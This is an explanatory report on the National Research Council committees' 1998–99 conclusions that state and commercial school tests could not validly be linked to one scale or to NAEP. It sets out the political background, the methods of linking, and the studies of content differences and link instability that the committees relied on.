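# The US National Research Council's findings on linking different state tests to a common scale

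## What Congress asked and what the committees concluded

Linking is any statistical method for expressing scores on one test in terms of scores on another. Testing companies routinely link successive versions of the same exam. American states and school districts choose their own tests, buying some from publishers and commissioning others, so students in Maine and Texas often answer different questions. In 1997 the US Congress asked whether linking could put the results of all the school tests then in use on one scale. Two committees of the National Research Council, the body through which the US national academies advise the federal government, studied the problem. The first told Congress in 1998 that the full range of tests could not be put on a common scale. In 1999 the second reported that placing a few questions from a national test inside state tests would not give students valid national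 scores either.

### The dispute over national tests

The request arose from a dispute over a proposal by President Bill Clinton. In his State of the Union address on February 4, 1997, Clinton announced Voluntary National Tests in reading for 4th graders (aged nine or ten) and mathematics for 8th graders (13 or 14). States, or school districts acting alone, would decide whether to take part, and the decision would not affect their federal aid. In *Statement on House of Representatives Action on Voluntary National Testing*, Clinton (1997) argued that the tests would raise expectations and let parents measure their own children's progress. No existing test served the same purpose. Almost every state tested nearly all its students in some grades, but the tests varied from state to state, as Riddle explained in *National Tests* (1998), a Congressional Research Service briefing. The National Assessment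 of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of what students know, tested only a sample of students.

NAEP could not take on the work because Congress had forbidden it to report on individual students, as Education Week (1997) noted. The new tests would follow NAEP's outline of each subject and, according to Education Week (1998), give each child a result in NAEP's categories of basic, proficient and advanced.

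The House Committee on Education and the Workforce laid out the Republican case against the plan at length in *Prohibition on Federally Sponsored National Testing* (1998), arguing that no law specifically authorized the tests, that state and local control was the hallmark of American education, and that all 50 states already had their own tests. Riddle noted that other critics feared schools would teach whatever the tests covered, so that even a voluntary test would steer the curriculum. Some Democrats objected too. Hoff (1998) reported in *National Tests, Albeit Weaker, Survive Attack* that black and Hispanic members expected conservatives to use poor results in city schools as an argument for school vouchers. On September 16, 1997, the House voted 295 to 125 to deny the project any money.

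Opponents' alternative was to have statisticians translate the scores that students already earned on state and commercial tests into one national scale. If this could be done, parents would get their comparison without a new federal test. Bill Goodling, who chaired the House education committee and led the opposition, said he would wait for an expert answer on whether it was possible before deciding how to handle national testing (Education Week, 1998).

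Congress requested that answer in Public Law 105-78, a compromise that Clinton signed on November 13, 1997. The law barred any trial or use of the tests for the fiscal year but let question writing continue under the National Assessment Governing Board, the bipartisan panel that oversees NAEP. It also ordered three studies from the National Academy of Sciences, including one on linking. *Uncommon Measures* (Feuer, Holland and colleagues, 1999) reprints the text, which directed the Academy to determine whether "an equivalency scale can be developed" that would allow comparison of commercial standardized tests and state assessments with each other and with NAEP. Congress wanted an interim report by June 15, 1998 and a final one by September 1.

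### Two committees, three reports

The Research Council appointed its Committee on Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests in January 1998, chaired by the statistician Paul Holland. The committee reviewed earlier research and surveyed the tests in use, concentrating on the two subjects and grades that Clinton had picked, but ran no linking study of its own. Some of the research was by committee members. Robert Linn, Vonda Kiplinger and Peter Pashley had all worked on attempts to link other tests to NAEP, which was part of what Congress was asking for.

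The National Research Council's interim report, *Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests*, came out in June 1998 with two negative conclusions. The final report, *Uncommon Measures*, kept both and added two more.

Students were originally due to take Clinton's national tests in spring 1999, but the Governing Board had already postponed them to March 2001. In October 1998 the White House and Congress compromised again in a large spending law, Public Law 105-277. It barred spending federal money to put into use any new national test that Congress had not explicitly authorized, but it let the board keep drafting questions. The board's chairman now thought the tests would probably start in spring 2002. Congress never authorized them, and they never went into use.

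The same law led to the second committee. With a new test blocked and linking in doubt, politicians turned to embedding, which means placing part of one test inside or alongside another to get a score on the first without giving all of it. For example, a state could add a block of NAEP questions to its own exam. The National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) records that policy makers who had read the first report wanted to know, among other things, whether it was possible to "sprinkle" a few items from one test through another and extract the results separately. Achieve, a group founded by governors and business leaders, was exploring embedding with 20 states when the law passed, but dropped the idea after examining the technical and practical difficulties.

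This second committee accepted the first one's conclusions without re-examining them. It asked whether embedding part of a national test in state tests could provide a common measure, meaning a single scale on which a given score supports the same conclusion wherever and however a student obtained it. It concluded that embedding would not do this for individual students as long as the tests, or the conditions of testing, differed substantially.

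### How NAEP works

In both requests, Congress treated NAEP as the natural scale for reporting results, but NAEP's design makes that difficult. The federal government has used it since 1969 to measure what American students know as a group. NAEP reports results on a scale from 0 to 500 and as achievement levels. Within a single grade, scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 30 to 35 points. The achievement levels are basic, proficient and advanced, and each has a cut score and a written description of the skills that students at that level should have. Another Academy panel had just called the process for setting these levels "fundamentally flawed", but the linking committee did not take up that dispute.

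Each student takes only part of the assessment. The organizers divide the questions into blocks and give each student a booklet with a few of them, generally three blocks of 15 minutes or two of 25. They vary the blocks across booklets so that the same number of students answer each block. This method, called matrix sampling, lets the survey cover far more material than any one child could sit through, and the answers, pooled over many students, give a good estimate of how a whole population performs.

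NAEP gives very little information about a single child. No booklet fully represents the assessment, and less than an hour of answers leaves a wide margin of error. Such errors mostly cancel in the average for a large group, because random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the number of people in it, but they do not cancel in one student's score. Anyone who wanted to translate a child's state test result into a NAEP result therefore faced the problem that no child had a proper NAEP result.

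The National Research Council committee thought researchers could overcome this obstacle by giving a national sample of students both the test to be linked and a long form of NAEP, with perhaps six blocks. This would place each student on the NAEP scale with reasonable precision. Proposals for such a version existed, but nobody had carried them out. A longer NAEP would fix only the imprecision. It would still have no consequences for the students who took it, and its content would still follow a national consensus about each subject, whereas a state's test follows the state's own curriculum.

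### From a subject to a set of questions

Two tests with the same name can measure different things because of how test makers build them. A test's domain is the whole body of knowledge or skill about which its users want to draw conclusions. A short test can cover all of a small domain, such as one-digit multiplication, but a test of eight years of school mathematics can only sample its domain. A score's usefulness then depends on what it implies about the questions left out. If a student misses 10 of 20 words on a vocabulary test, the result matters mainly because it indicates how many of the thousands of other words in the domain the student is likely to know.

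The National Academies' *Environment for Embedding*, a chapter of the second committee's report, describes four stages in which test developers narrow a subject to a set of questions, using 8th-grade mathematics as the example. They first define the domain, including whether statistics belongs in it. They then write a framework, which lays out the content and the kinds of thinking to test. NAEP's framework distinguishes conceptual understanding, procedural knowledge and problem solving. Next, they write the specifications, or blueprint, which set how many questions cover each part of the framework, how many of them are multiple choice, and whether students may use a calculator. Finally, they write or select the questions.

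Each stage of test development leaves out some material, and two teams can make different choices at any stage. NAEP and the Third International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), an international survey of the same period, had very similar frameworks, but only NAEP included questions that students could best answer with a calculator. Some commercial tests gave much more weight to numerical operations than NAEP did. The kind of link possible between two tests depends largely on how many of these choices they share.

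### Kinds of link

The first committee used thermometers to explain linking. The formula F = (9/5)C + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so an American can read a 35-degree heat wave in Paris as 95 degrees. The conversion is exact, and it holds in every city and season because both scales measure the same thing.

Test scales resemble temperature scales in that their numbers are arbitrary, but they have little else in common. Two tests of reading, or two of mathematics, usually measure somewhat different mixtures of skills. Even when the content matches perfectly, as the National Research Council committee pointed out, analysts have to estimate the link from the scores of real test takers, and the estimate always carries some error. Statisticians can also calculate links that have no sensible interpretation, such as a formula that converts reading scores into mathematics scores.

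The committee distinguished four kinds of link. The strictest is equating, which applies to forms of one test built to the same blueprint, with about the same difficulty and reliability, given under the same conditions for the same purpose. A test taker should have no reason to prefer one form to another. The SAT, the college admissions test, is the usual example. In the simplest version, linear equating, a score *x* on form X becomes

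$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x - \mu_X)$$

on form Y, where μ is the average score on a form and σ the standard deviation. A score one standard deviation above average on X thus turns into the score one standard deviation above average on Y. Equipercentile equating does the same job along the whole distribution. If 75 percent of a population score 122 or less on one form and 257 or less on the other, then 122 and 257 count as equivalent.

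Calibration links tests that share a framework but differ in specifications, such as length or difficulty. A short screening test and the full-length test it is based on are a typical pair. Their scores can be placed on one scale, but a converted score from the short test still has a larger margin of error, which users may easily forget.

Projection does not assume that the two tests measure the same thing. Analysts use regression on data from people who took both tests to predict scores on one from scores on the other. Unlike a temperature conversion, the prediction works in only one direction. For example, if the tests have a correlation of 0.8, a student two standard deviations above average on test A has a predicted score 1.6 standard deviations above average on test B. Applying the reverse regression to that 1.6 gives 1.28 on test A, not the original 2. Projected scores also bunch toward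 the middle, so too few students land in the top and bottom categories. This is a problem if the purpose is to tell parents whether their child is "advanced".

The weakest kind of link is distribution matching, which the committee called statistical moderation. The analyst treats two scores as equivalent when they hold the same place in two score distributions, even if different people took the tests. The calculation can be identical to equipercentile equating, but it lacks the common blueprint and comparable groups of test takers that give the calculation its meaning in equating. The committee thought such links were good only for very general comparisons.

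The National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, a chapter of the interim report, distinguishes two ways any of these links can fail, through a lack of accuracy or a lack of consistency. Accuracy is like the margin of error in an opinion poll and improves with the number of test takers. Consistency, or subgroup stability, requires the link to come out the same whichever group of test takers the analyst uses to compute it, such as boys or girls, New Yorkers or Californians. If the link differs between boys and girls, a boy and a girl with the same score on the first test can expect different scores on the second. A single conversion table will then overestimate one student's score and underestimate the other's, and collecting more data will not correct this.

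### The four conclusions

Congress had asked for a feasibility study, and the committee took feasibility to require both practicality and validity. A link was practical if someone could calculate it with reasonable cost and labor. Validity, which the committee treated as the central criterion, meant that the linked scores could support the conclusions people would draw from them, so a link could be easy to compute and still not be feasible.

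The National Academies committee also observed in its interim findings that linking just 15 state tests to one another means linking more than 100 separate pairs (15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105), each with its own data collection, analysis and checking. States kept changing their tests, so much of this work would have to be repeated regularly. Linking every test to NAEP instead would require fewer links, but NAEP does not give scores for individual students.

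The National Research Council committee's conclusions, the first two from June 1998 and the others from the final report, were these:

1. It is not feasible to compare the "full array" of commercial and state achievement tests then in use with one another by developing a single equivalency or linking scale.
2. It is not feasible to report individual students' scores from that full array on the NAEP scale, or to transform those individual scores into the NAEP achievement levels.
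3. Under limited conditions it may be possible to calculate a link between two tests, but multiple factors affect the validity of what people infer from the linked scores. The factors are the tests' content, format and margins of error; the uses intended for them and the uses actually made of them; and the consequences attached to their results. Where tests differ on any of these, some limited interpretations may be defensible and others would not be.
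4. Where the aim is to give individual students a score on the NAEP scale and a place in its achievement levels, linking most existing tests to NAEP will be "problematic". Unless a test is very similar to NAEP in content, format and uses, the link is likely to be unstable and potentially misleading.

In its fourth conclusion, the committee noted that an expanded NAEP could in theory support such reporting, though the few attempts to do so had produced limited and mixed results. Linking studies continued to multiply after 1999, and in response Dorans (2020) restated the committee's conclusions in *Uncommon Measures Revisited*, a report for the Educational Testing Service.

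### How far the verdict reaches

The committee's first conclusion, that the full array of tests cannot go on one scale, does not rule out linking some pairs of tests. The interim report expressly exempted different forms of the same test. Publishers regularly link a new edition to the old one, and when a state changes suppliers, the new publisher often links the two tests so that the state can keep following its trends.

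In the months after June 1998, the committee also considered whether a smaller set of tests could be linked, even though the full set could not. It was only slightly more optimistic about this. Using fewer tests helps only if the remaining ones are very similar in several important ways, so even two tests can be too different to link.

The second and fourth conclusions concern individual students. A link too imprecise to place one child may still give a usable estimate of how a state or district did, partly because some errors average out. Analysts working with groups can also build the test takers' demographic makeup into the link. They could not properly do this when reporting a child's score, because two children from different demographic groups would then get different results for identical answers.

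The committee took no position on whether the country should have national tests, but its findings caused problems for both sides. Opponents lost their proposed substitute, which was to link existing tests. Clinton's tests were going to report results in NAEP's achievement levels, so they would also have needed a link to NAEP and faced the difficulties described in the fourth conclusion.

The committee also left policy makers and educators to decide how much error to tolerate. All tests contain error, linking can add to it, and responsible people may disagree about how much is too much for a given purpose. This is a little at odds with the flat "not feasible" of the first two conclusions, because that judgment requires some standard of acceptable error and the committee set no numerical one. The third and fourth conclusions, with "may be possible" and "problematic", fit better with leaving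 the decision to others. The firmness of the first two must rest on the size of the errors that researchers had found. Few people would have thought the existing links unusable if they had been off by only a point or two on the NAEP scale.

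## Comparisons of what the tests contained and how they asked it

The first committee's main conclusions covered all the state and commercial tests then in use, so it had to find out how much those tests differed. It relied on surveys in which state officials listed their testing programs and on studies that compared the tests directly.

### What the states used

In the late 1990s, officials in 50 states and about 15,000 school districts decided which tests their students took. According to the National Research Council committee, the choice had been much narrower thirty years earlier, when achievement tests were almost always multiple-choice tests that ranked students against one another. Since then, many states had rewritten their curriculum goals and had either commissioned tests to match or asked publishers to adapt existing ones. Some added writing samples or portfolios of student work.

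The committee tabulated every state's tests for the 1996–97 school year and, from the previous year's survey, what each state used its tests for. The information came from the states' own testing directors. Four states give an idea of the range:

| State | Tests | Decisions about students | Decisions about schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Stanford Achievement Test 9 (commercial); state tests, including a high school exit exam | High school graduation | Performance reports |
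| Iowa | No state program; about 99 percent of districts chose to give the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills (commercial) | None | None |
| Maryland | State performance assessment; state functional and writing tests; Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills (commercial) | High school graduation | Performance reports, accreditation |
| Vermont | Voluntary program with a mathematics exam and portfolios in mathematics and writing | None | Performance reports |

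Some states had no suitable score to link. In 1997–98, Nebraska ran no statewide tests, and Wyoming's only state program covered vocational education. The National Academies committee on embedding found that 27 states reported a separate score for 4th-grade reading that year and 39 reported one for 8th-grade mathematics. Only 25 reported both, although these were the two subjects and grades in Clinton's plan.

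States that bought the same test series did not always use the same edition. Hawaii used the eighth edition of the Stanford test, while Alabama, Arizona and others used the ninth. Using different tests could be a problem even within one state. In 1996 California's legislature decided to let school districts choose tests from an approved list and told the state education department to put the results on one scale. More than 40 tests were proposed, according to the National Academies interim report. The state concluded that stable links would be too difficult to develop, dropped the plan and chose a single test for all its schools.

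The surveys recorded the tests' names and uses, which give only a rough idea of how different two tests were. Tests with different names could still ask much the same questions, and someone had to read the tests to find out whether they did.

### What the tests covered

The interim report concluded that the content of state and commercial tests was not generally comparable, even in the same subject. One state's 8th-grade mathematics test might concentrate on multiplication, division and other operations, while another's might stress pattern recognition and other preparation for algebra. One 4th-grade reading test might emphasize vocabulary and basic comprehension, while another might give more weight to judging how an author handles a theme.

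For mathematics, the committee cited a 1993 study in which Lloyd Bond and Richard Jaeger had judges compare several state tests with NAEP's pool of 8th-grade questions. It also cited a project by Patricia Kenney and Edward Silver to analyze the content of state and NAEP mathematics tests, but its reference list includes only a summary of the proposal. Direct comparisons were therefore fairly scarce, and the committee based much of its case on an argument about how people make tests.

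The National Research Council argued that test makers sample the same domain in different ways. In mathematics, test makers had some common guidance from the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, whose 1989 standards listed topics such as algebra, geometry and statistics, and processes such as reasoning and problem solving. Publishers widely adopted these standards in general terms but could still differ on how much of each topic to test in a given grade.

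Reading tests tended to emphasize one of four skills: recognizing words, understanding a passage, knowing vocabulary, or finding and combining information from several texts. The National Research Council committee noted that the correlations among these skills were moderate to low, so a child who does well on one may do poorly on another.

Suppose one mathematics test gives 70 percent of its weight to arithmetic and 30 percent to algebra, and a second test reverses the weights. Ana can answer 90 percent of arithmetic questions and 50 percent of algebra questions. Ben can answer 60 percent and 85 percent. On the first test Ana scores 78 and Ben 67.5, but on the second Ana scores 62 and Ben 77.5. No conversion table can correct this, because any sensible table gives the higher scorer on the first test the higher converted score. It would therefore place Ana above Ben on the second test, where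 Ben does better.

Tests of the same subject and grade can also sample different parts of the subject because they have different purposes. A test meant to rank individual students quickly will use few questions on few topics, as long as the scores are reliable. Most questions will be of medium difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard ones to spread students out. A test meant to hold schools to account will usually cover more of the subject and include complex tasks, partly because teachers are likely to teach whatever is on the test.

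Commercial tests looked more alike than state tests did, but the committee found that the three best-known series (the Iowa Tests, the Stanford test and TerraNova) differed in framework, emphasis and difficulty. Some of these differences were deliberate, since publishers aimed at particular markets and school officials often picked a test because of the ways it differed from its rivals.

Data from Iowa show how much the choice of test content can affect achievement trends. Until 1977 the mathematics part of the Iowa Tests covered concepts and problem solving, with no separate test of computation. The publisher added one in 1978, but the state's annual trend figures still left it out of the mathematics total. The National Academies committee compared the 8th-grade results for 1978 to 1998 with and without computation. Achievement rose steadily until the early 1990s and then stayed about level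 when computation was excluded, but peaked in 1991 and then fell steadily when it was included.

During the 1990s, the mathematics total for Iowa's 8th graders was stable if it excluded computation and declined if it included computation, even though both totals came from the same testing program. Falling computation scores must have caused the decline. If analysts had worked out a link in 1991 to predict the total with computation from the total without it, their predictions for later years would have been too high.

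Differences in curriculum can have a similar effect. The embedding committee imagined two states that give the same 8th-grade test, which emphasizes algebra. Most students in the first state study algebra in 8th grade, while those in the second study probability and data analysis that year and start algebra a year later. A low score in the second state is good evidence that a student does not know much algebra, but poor evidence that the student is weak in mathematics, because the test covers little of what that student has been learning.

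Even tests with the same blueprint can favor different students by chance, because students with equal overall ability find different questions easy. This affects short tests most, since each question counts for more. These differences tend to even out on a longer test, but adding questions doesn't remove a difference in emphasis like the one between Ana's and Ben's tests.

### How the tests asked their questions

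Tests also differed in the kind of answer they required. Students pick from the answers offered in selected-response questions, such as multiple choice, and supply their own in constructed-response questions, from a single number to an essay. By the late 1990s, many tests mixed the two in varying proportions.

The National Academies interim report used two tests given in Maryland to illustrate how much tests of the same content area can differ. Some students took both. The state's performance assessment consisted entirely of tasks built around a few reading passages or scenarios. Students had to construct their own answers, and many of the tasks were hard. The commercial test covered a wider range of traditional objectives with multiple-choice questions at all levels of difficulty. Maryland used three new forms of its own test every year but the same form of the commercial test, and only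 its own test counted in the formal evaluation of schools.

A test's format can affect scores for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of the subject. Students who have rarely written long answers may skip questions that require them, which makes their scores misleadingly low. If their test is linked to a multiple-choice test, analysts may struggle to tell whether a difference in scores reflects what students know or the format of the questions.

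In some subjects the format also changes the skill being tested. Multiple-choice questions can test grammar, punctuation and editing, while an essay tests composition. Students who do well on the multiple-choice questions may tend to write well too, but the National Research Council committee warned that predicting one score from the other could be misleading.

Written answers also introduce error through the people who grade them. Machines can mark multiple-choice answers cheaply and very consistently, but the consistency of human raters depends on how specific their scoring guide is, on their expertise and training, and on how closely someone checks their work. Several studies found that even a student's handwriting affected the marks. Scoring practices varied among states, and two guides could reward different aspects of the same answer. Such inconsistencies make a link less stable. For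 example, if raters are stricter one year than the next, students with the same skills will get different scores, and the link will carry that difference to the other test's scale.

Format can affect comparisons between states as well as between students. NAEP's first state-by-state mathematics assessment, in 1990, included both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Robert Linn, Lorrie Shepard and Elizabeth Hartka scored the two sets separately and found that the states ranked in a different order on each.

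Clinton's Voluntary National Tests were to use NAEP's achievement levels, but their planned mix of question formats also differed from NAEP's. The plan called for 80 percent multiple-choice questions and 20 percent constructed-response questions, while NAEP's mix was roughly half and half.

Linn and colleagues' work also suggests how much the mix of question types could matter for the achievement levels. The National Research Council committee reported the most extreme case, which came from one subject in the 1990 state assessment. In that case, 78 percent of students would have reached "basic" or higher on the selected-response questions, but only 3 percent on the extended-response questions, which call for longer written answers. The gaps in other NAEP assessments were smaller but still substantial.

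The figures also depend on how NAEP set its cut scores, so they don't by themselves show that three-quarters of students could recognize a correct answer but not produce one. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017) describes the method used in 1992. Each judge imagined a student on the border of an achievement level and estimated the probability that this student would answer each question correctly. The sum of these probabilities was the judge's cut score, and the panel averaged these cut scores. For written answers that could earn several points, judges estimated the borderline student's average score instead.

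Suppose the judges expect a student on the border of "basic" to earn half the points on each type of question. If they overestimate how well such students do on questions with written answers, many students will reach the cut score for multiple-choice questions and very few will reach the one for written answers. The percentages of students who pass then reflect the judges' expectations as well as the students' skills.

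The National Research Council's *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (1999), which called the level-setting process "fundamentally flawed", cited earlier evaluators' finding that judges set notably different cut scores for different types of question. The location of a level therefore depended on the mix of questions in the test. Some measurement experts, including Michael Kane and William Mehrens, defended the process.

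The 78 and 3 percent figures are therefore strong evidence that the meaning of "basic" can change with the questions asked, though only weak evidence of how much students' abilities vary with format. On the full mix of questions in NAEP's 1992 mathematics assessment, between 61 and 64 percent of students reached "basic", depending on the grade. A national test with far fewer written questions could not safely use the label without checking that it still meant the same thing.

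Researchers also disagreed about how much tests gained from long written answers. *Improving the Information Value of Performance Items in Large Scale Assessments* (1997), a paper for a panel studying NAEP's validity, questioned whether such answers revealed anything that cheaper multiple-choice and short-answer questions did not. It cited research outside NAEP suggesting that including them might make a test measure a broad subject less accurately. If long answers reveal nothing extra, tests with different formats might measure more similar skills than they appear to. The tests would still differ in reliability, and the problem with the cut scores would remain.

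### Percentile ranks and proficiency labels

Many commercial tests reported a student's percentile rank, the percentage of a comparison group, or norm group, that scored lower. The 85th percentile on one test did not necessarily represent the same achievement as the 85th percentile on another, because each norm group was a sample of students whom the publisher had tested when it developed the test, and each publisher had its own view of what made a suitable sample.

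Suppose the scores in two norm groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the first group's average ability is half a standard deviation higher. The 85th percentile is about 1.04 standard deviations above a group's average. A student at the 85th percentile of the first group is therefore about 1.54 standard deviations above the second group's average, which is about its 94th percentile. Two students who are both told they are at the 85th percentile can thus differ considerably in ability. Parents and officials cannot tell from the published percentiles how far apart the two groups are, so they cannot correct for the difference.

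The National Research Council committee compared percentile ranks to the order of climbers on a mountain, which shows who is ahead but not how far up anyone has climbed. The alternative is to set a fixed standard, such as "proficient", and report who has reached it. Parents can learn more from this about what their child can do, but only if the standard is about equally hard to reach on different tests.

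Linn (2003), in *Performance Standards*, reported figures that the testing researcher H. D. Hoover had collected from three national publishers and NAEP. The publishers' tests classed 24, 40 and 55 percent of 4th graders as proficient or better in reading, compared with 31 percent on NAEP. In mathematics the publishers' figures were 15, 34 and 44 percent, and NAEP's was 26 percent. All these figures were meant to describe American 4th graders, so most of the variation probably came from where each organization had set its standard.

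Linn concluded that percentile ranks had a more consistent meaning across tests than proficiency labels. That seems right for tests whose publishers all tried to sample the whole country. Their norm groups may have differed, but one publisher's "proficient" category included more than twice as many children as another's. Replacing percentiles with labels could make parents' comparisons between tests worse.

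### How much the differences matter

The interim report found that the lack of strong comparability in content and format "prevents the development of reliable and valid linkages". Reading the tests side by side cannot establish this on its own, because tests with different content may still produce very similar scores. Students who are good at arithmetic are often good at algebra too, and the stronger that relationship is, the less it matters which of the two a test emphasizes.

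The two imaginary mathematics tests from earlier, with weights of 70 and 30 percent in opposite directions, can show how large this effect is. If arithmetic and algebra scores have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, and measurement error is ignored, the correlation between the two tests is

$$\frac{0.42 + 0.58r}{0.58 + 0.42r}$$

If *r* is 0.8, the tests have a correlation of about 0.97 and rank students almost identically. If *r* is 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.84, and many more students will do noticeably better on one test than on the other. An expert comparing the questions would find the same difference in content in both cases. The value of *r* can also vary from place to place, for instance because some schools teach algebra earlier, so the same difference in content may matter much more in one state than in another.

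The effects of format are just as hard to predict. The National Research Council committee noted that moving a test from paper to computer had so far made little difference to what it measured. But researchers who compared hands-on tasks with computer simulations of them found large differences in the results.

Comparing content can still rule out links that make no sense. When Virginia switched from the Iowa Tests to the Stanford 9 in 1997, officials judged the content in some subjects too different for a meaningful link. Mathematics, reading and language looked similar enough to try, but the state still had to give both tests to the same students to find out how well the scores agreed.

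## Links made by matching score distributions

Giving two tests to the same students is slow and expensive. Distribution matching avoids this because it uses only results that each testing program already has. Once NAEP began reporting state results in 1990, researchers could match them to scores on each state's own test.

### How the matching works

Linear matching uses the same formula as linear equating. With a slope, *B*, and a constant, *A*, the formula is

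$$B=\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X},\qquad A=\mu_Y-B\mu_X,\qquad y=A+Bx$$

Johnson (1998), in *Linking The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)*, used this method to put NAEP's 8th-grade mathematics results on the scale of TIMSS, the international survey. The slope was 2.498 and the constant was −180.13, so NAEP's national average of 272 becomes about 499 on the TIMSS scale, and a score of 282 becomes about 524.

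A straight line works well only if the two distributions have the same shape. Equipercentile matching, which pairs the scores at the same percentile, does not need this. If *F*(*x*) is the proportion of test takers who score *x* or lower on the first test, and *G*(*y*) is the same proportion for the second, the converted score is

$$e(x)=G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

*Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Linn and Kiplinger, 1994) used this method for a state that gave its 8th graders the Stanford Achievement Test. In 1990, a Stanford mathematics score of 47 was at the 25th percentile and a score of 65 was at the 50th. The state's NAEP scores at those percentiles were 229 and 253, so 47 converts to 229 and 65 to 253. A score of 53, a third of the way from 47 to 65, converts to about 237.

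In that range, one Stanford point corresponds to about 1.3 NAEP points. Between the 5th and 10th percentiles, it corresponds to about 2.2, so a single straight line would not fit both ranges.

According to the National Research Council committee, analysts can use distribution matching to equate two tests only if the tests have the same content and format. The groups taking them must also be randomly assigned from a single population and tested at the same time under the same conditions.

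Random assignment matters because the method attributes every difference between the two distributions to the tests. If the students who took NAEP were more able by 0.2 standard deviations than those who took the state test, the analyst would mistake their advantage for a difference in the scales, and every converted score would be about 7 NAEP points too high. Differences in timing or motivation can distort the link in the same way.

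### Why matching always produces a conversion table

The calculation works for any two sets of scores, because any set of scores has an average, a standard deviation and percentiles. An analyst could match mathematics scores to measurements of grip strength and get a table that lists a grip strength for every mathematics score. The formulas contain no term for how the same person does on both tests, so the table would look just as precise as one for two forms of the same exam.

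Even a close resemblance between two tests' score distributions is no evidence that the tests measure the same thing. Johnson illustrated this with two pairs of invented tests. The first pair had almost identical distributions but a correlation of 0.02, while the second had visibly different distributions and a correlation of 0.98.

In the first pair, matching converts a score 1.28 standard deviations above average, at about the 90th percentile, to a score equally far above average on the second test. With a correlation of 0.02, people with that score would average only about 0.03 standard deviations above the mean on the second test. The conversion table is therefore no evidence that two scores are equivalent. To test equivalence, researchers have to give both tests to the same people or check whether the link holds for different groups.

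### The same score in four states

Ercikan (1997), in an article also titled *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress*, checked whether a link held from one state to another. Ercikan matched four states' results on commercial mathematics tests, expressed on the California Achievement Test scale, to the same states' 8th-grade NAEP results. This produced a separate link for each state and a fifth from the four states' combined data.

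The National Research Council committee reported that a California score of 56, about average for an 8th grader, became 254, 260, 268 or 274 on NAEP, depending on which state's link was used. If the links had been stable, these values would have been nearly the same. The highest and lowest differ by 20 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. One state's link would place a student at the middle of the national distribution, while the others would place the same student at the 57th to 72nd percentile.

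Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. Linn and Kiplinger estimated that samples of this size would give standard errors of only a couple of points. They reported that Ercikan's links also differed for high scorers, whose predicted NAEP score was 305 in one state and 325 in another.

Ercikan could not determine the cause of the differences. The tests covered only about half of NAEP's objectives, and the states may have differed in their students or in how hard those students tried. The tests also varied. The committee described them as slightly different versions of the California test, but Linn and Kiplinger reported that three of the four states used another series from the same publisher, the Comprehensive Tests of Basic Skills. The scores therefore had to go through the publisher's conversion first, which may have added to the differences. Ercikan concluded that such links were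 good only for rough estimates of the percentage of students at each NAEP achievement level.

### A measure of subgroup stability

Ercikan's comparison is a test of subgroup stability, with states as the groups. Researchers can summarize such a comparison in one number using a measure that Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced a year after the committee on linking, which Holland had chaired, published its final report. For a given score *x*, the root-mean-square difference is

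$$\mathrm{RMSD}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,[e_j(x)-e(x)]^2}}{\sigma_Y}$$

Here *e<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is the converted score from the link for group *j*, *e*(*x*) is the converted score from the link for everyone combined, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the group's weight, usually its share of the population. Dividing by σ<sub>Y</sub>, the standard deviation of the second test, expresses the result in standard deviations. If every group has the same link, the measure is zero.

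The RMSD for Ercikan's four values can be estimated by giving each state equal weight and using the mean of the four, 264, in place of the combined link. The states differ from this mean by −10, −4, 4 and 10 points. The squared differences average 58, and the square root of that is about 7.6 NAEP points. Dividing this by a standard deviation of 33 points gives an RMSD of about 0.23.

Whether an error of 0.23 is too large depends on what the link is for. The National Research Council committee advised developers to set a target for accuracy before building a link. It gave the example of comparing average scores in two districts, where developers might want a standard error below 0.05 standard deviations. An error of 0.23 would be too large for that comparison, and testing more students would not reduce it.

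A low RMSD is reassuring only if the groups differ in ways that could affect the link. If the groups are students born in odd months and students born in even months, even a link between mathematics and grip strength should be almost the same for both. Comparing groups with different curricula or different patterns of strengths is a much harder test.

### Boys and girls, 1990 and 1992

Linn and Kiplinger studied four states and had two years of results for each, so they could check whether a link stayed accurate over time. Two of the states, both using the Stanford test, had also recorded students' sex, which made it possible to compare links for girls and boys. If girls do relatively better on the state test than on NAEP, the same state score will convert to a lower NAEP score for girls than for boys.

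These were the results for one of the two states in 1990:

| Percentile | Stanford score | NAEP score, all students | NAEP score, boys' link | NAEP score, girls' link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 105 | 309 | 311 | 308 |
| 75 | 84 | 276 | 279 | 273 |
| 50 | 65 | 253 | 258 | 250 |
| 25 | 47 | 229 | 233 | 223 |
| 10 | 34 | 209 | 213 | 202 |
| 5 | 28 | 196 | 200 | 189 |

The two links nearly agreed for the best students but differed by 11 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, for the weakest. The report's abstract mistakenly puts the divergence at the high end. The standard error of the difference was at most about 2.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With boys and girls weighted equally, the RMSD is about 0.17 at a Stanford score of 34 and 0.05 at a score of 105. In the other state the gap was smaller, reaching 8 points at the 10th percentile and falling to almost zero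 at the top.

Differences in content were an obvious possible explanation. When Bond and Jaeger's judges sorted the questions on commercial tests into NAEP's categories, a disproportionate number fell under numbers and operations. Linn and Kiplinger therefore repeated the matching with NAEP's separate scale for that topic. The gaps between boys and girls remained about as large, so matching the tests more closely by topic did not make the link stable.

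They then used each state's 1990 link to predict its 1992 NAEP results from its 1992 state test. At the median, the predictions were off by 0 to 5 points, which fits the 0 to 0.15 standard deviations that the National Research Council committee reported. The errors were often larger toward the ends of the distribution. In one state, the 90th and 95th percentiles on NAEP were both 10 points higher than predicted, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

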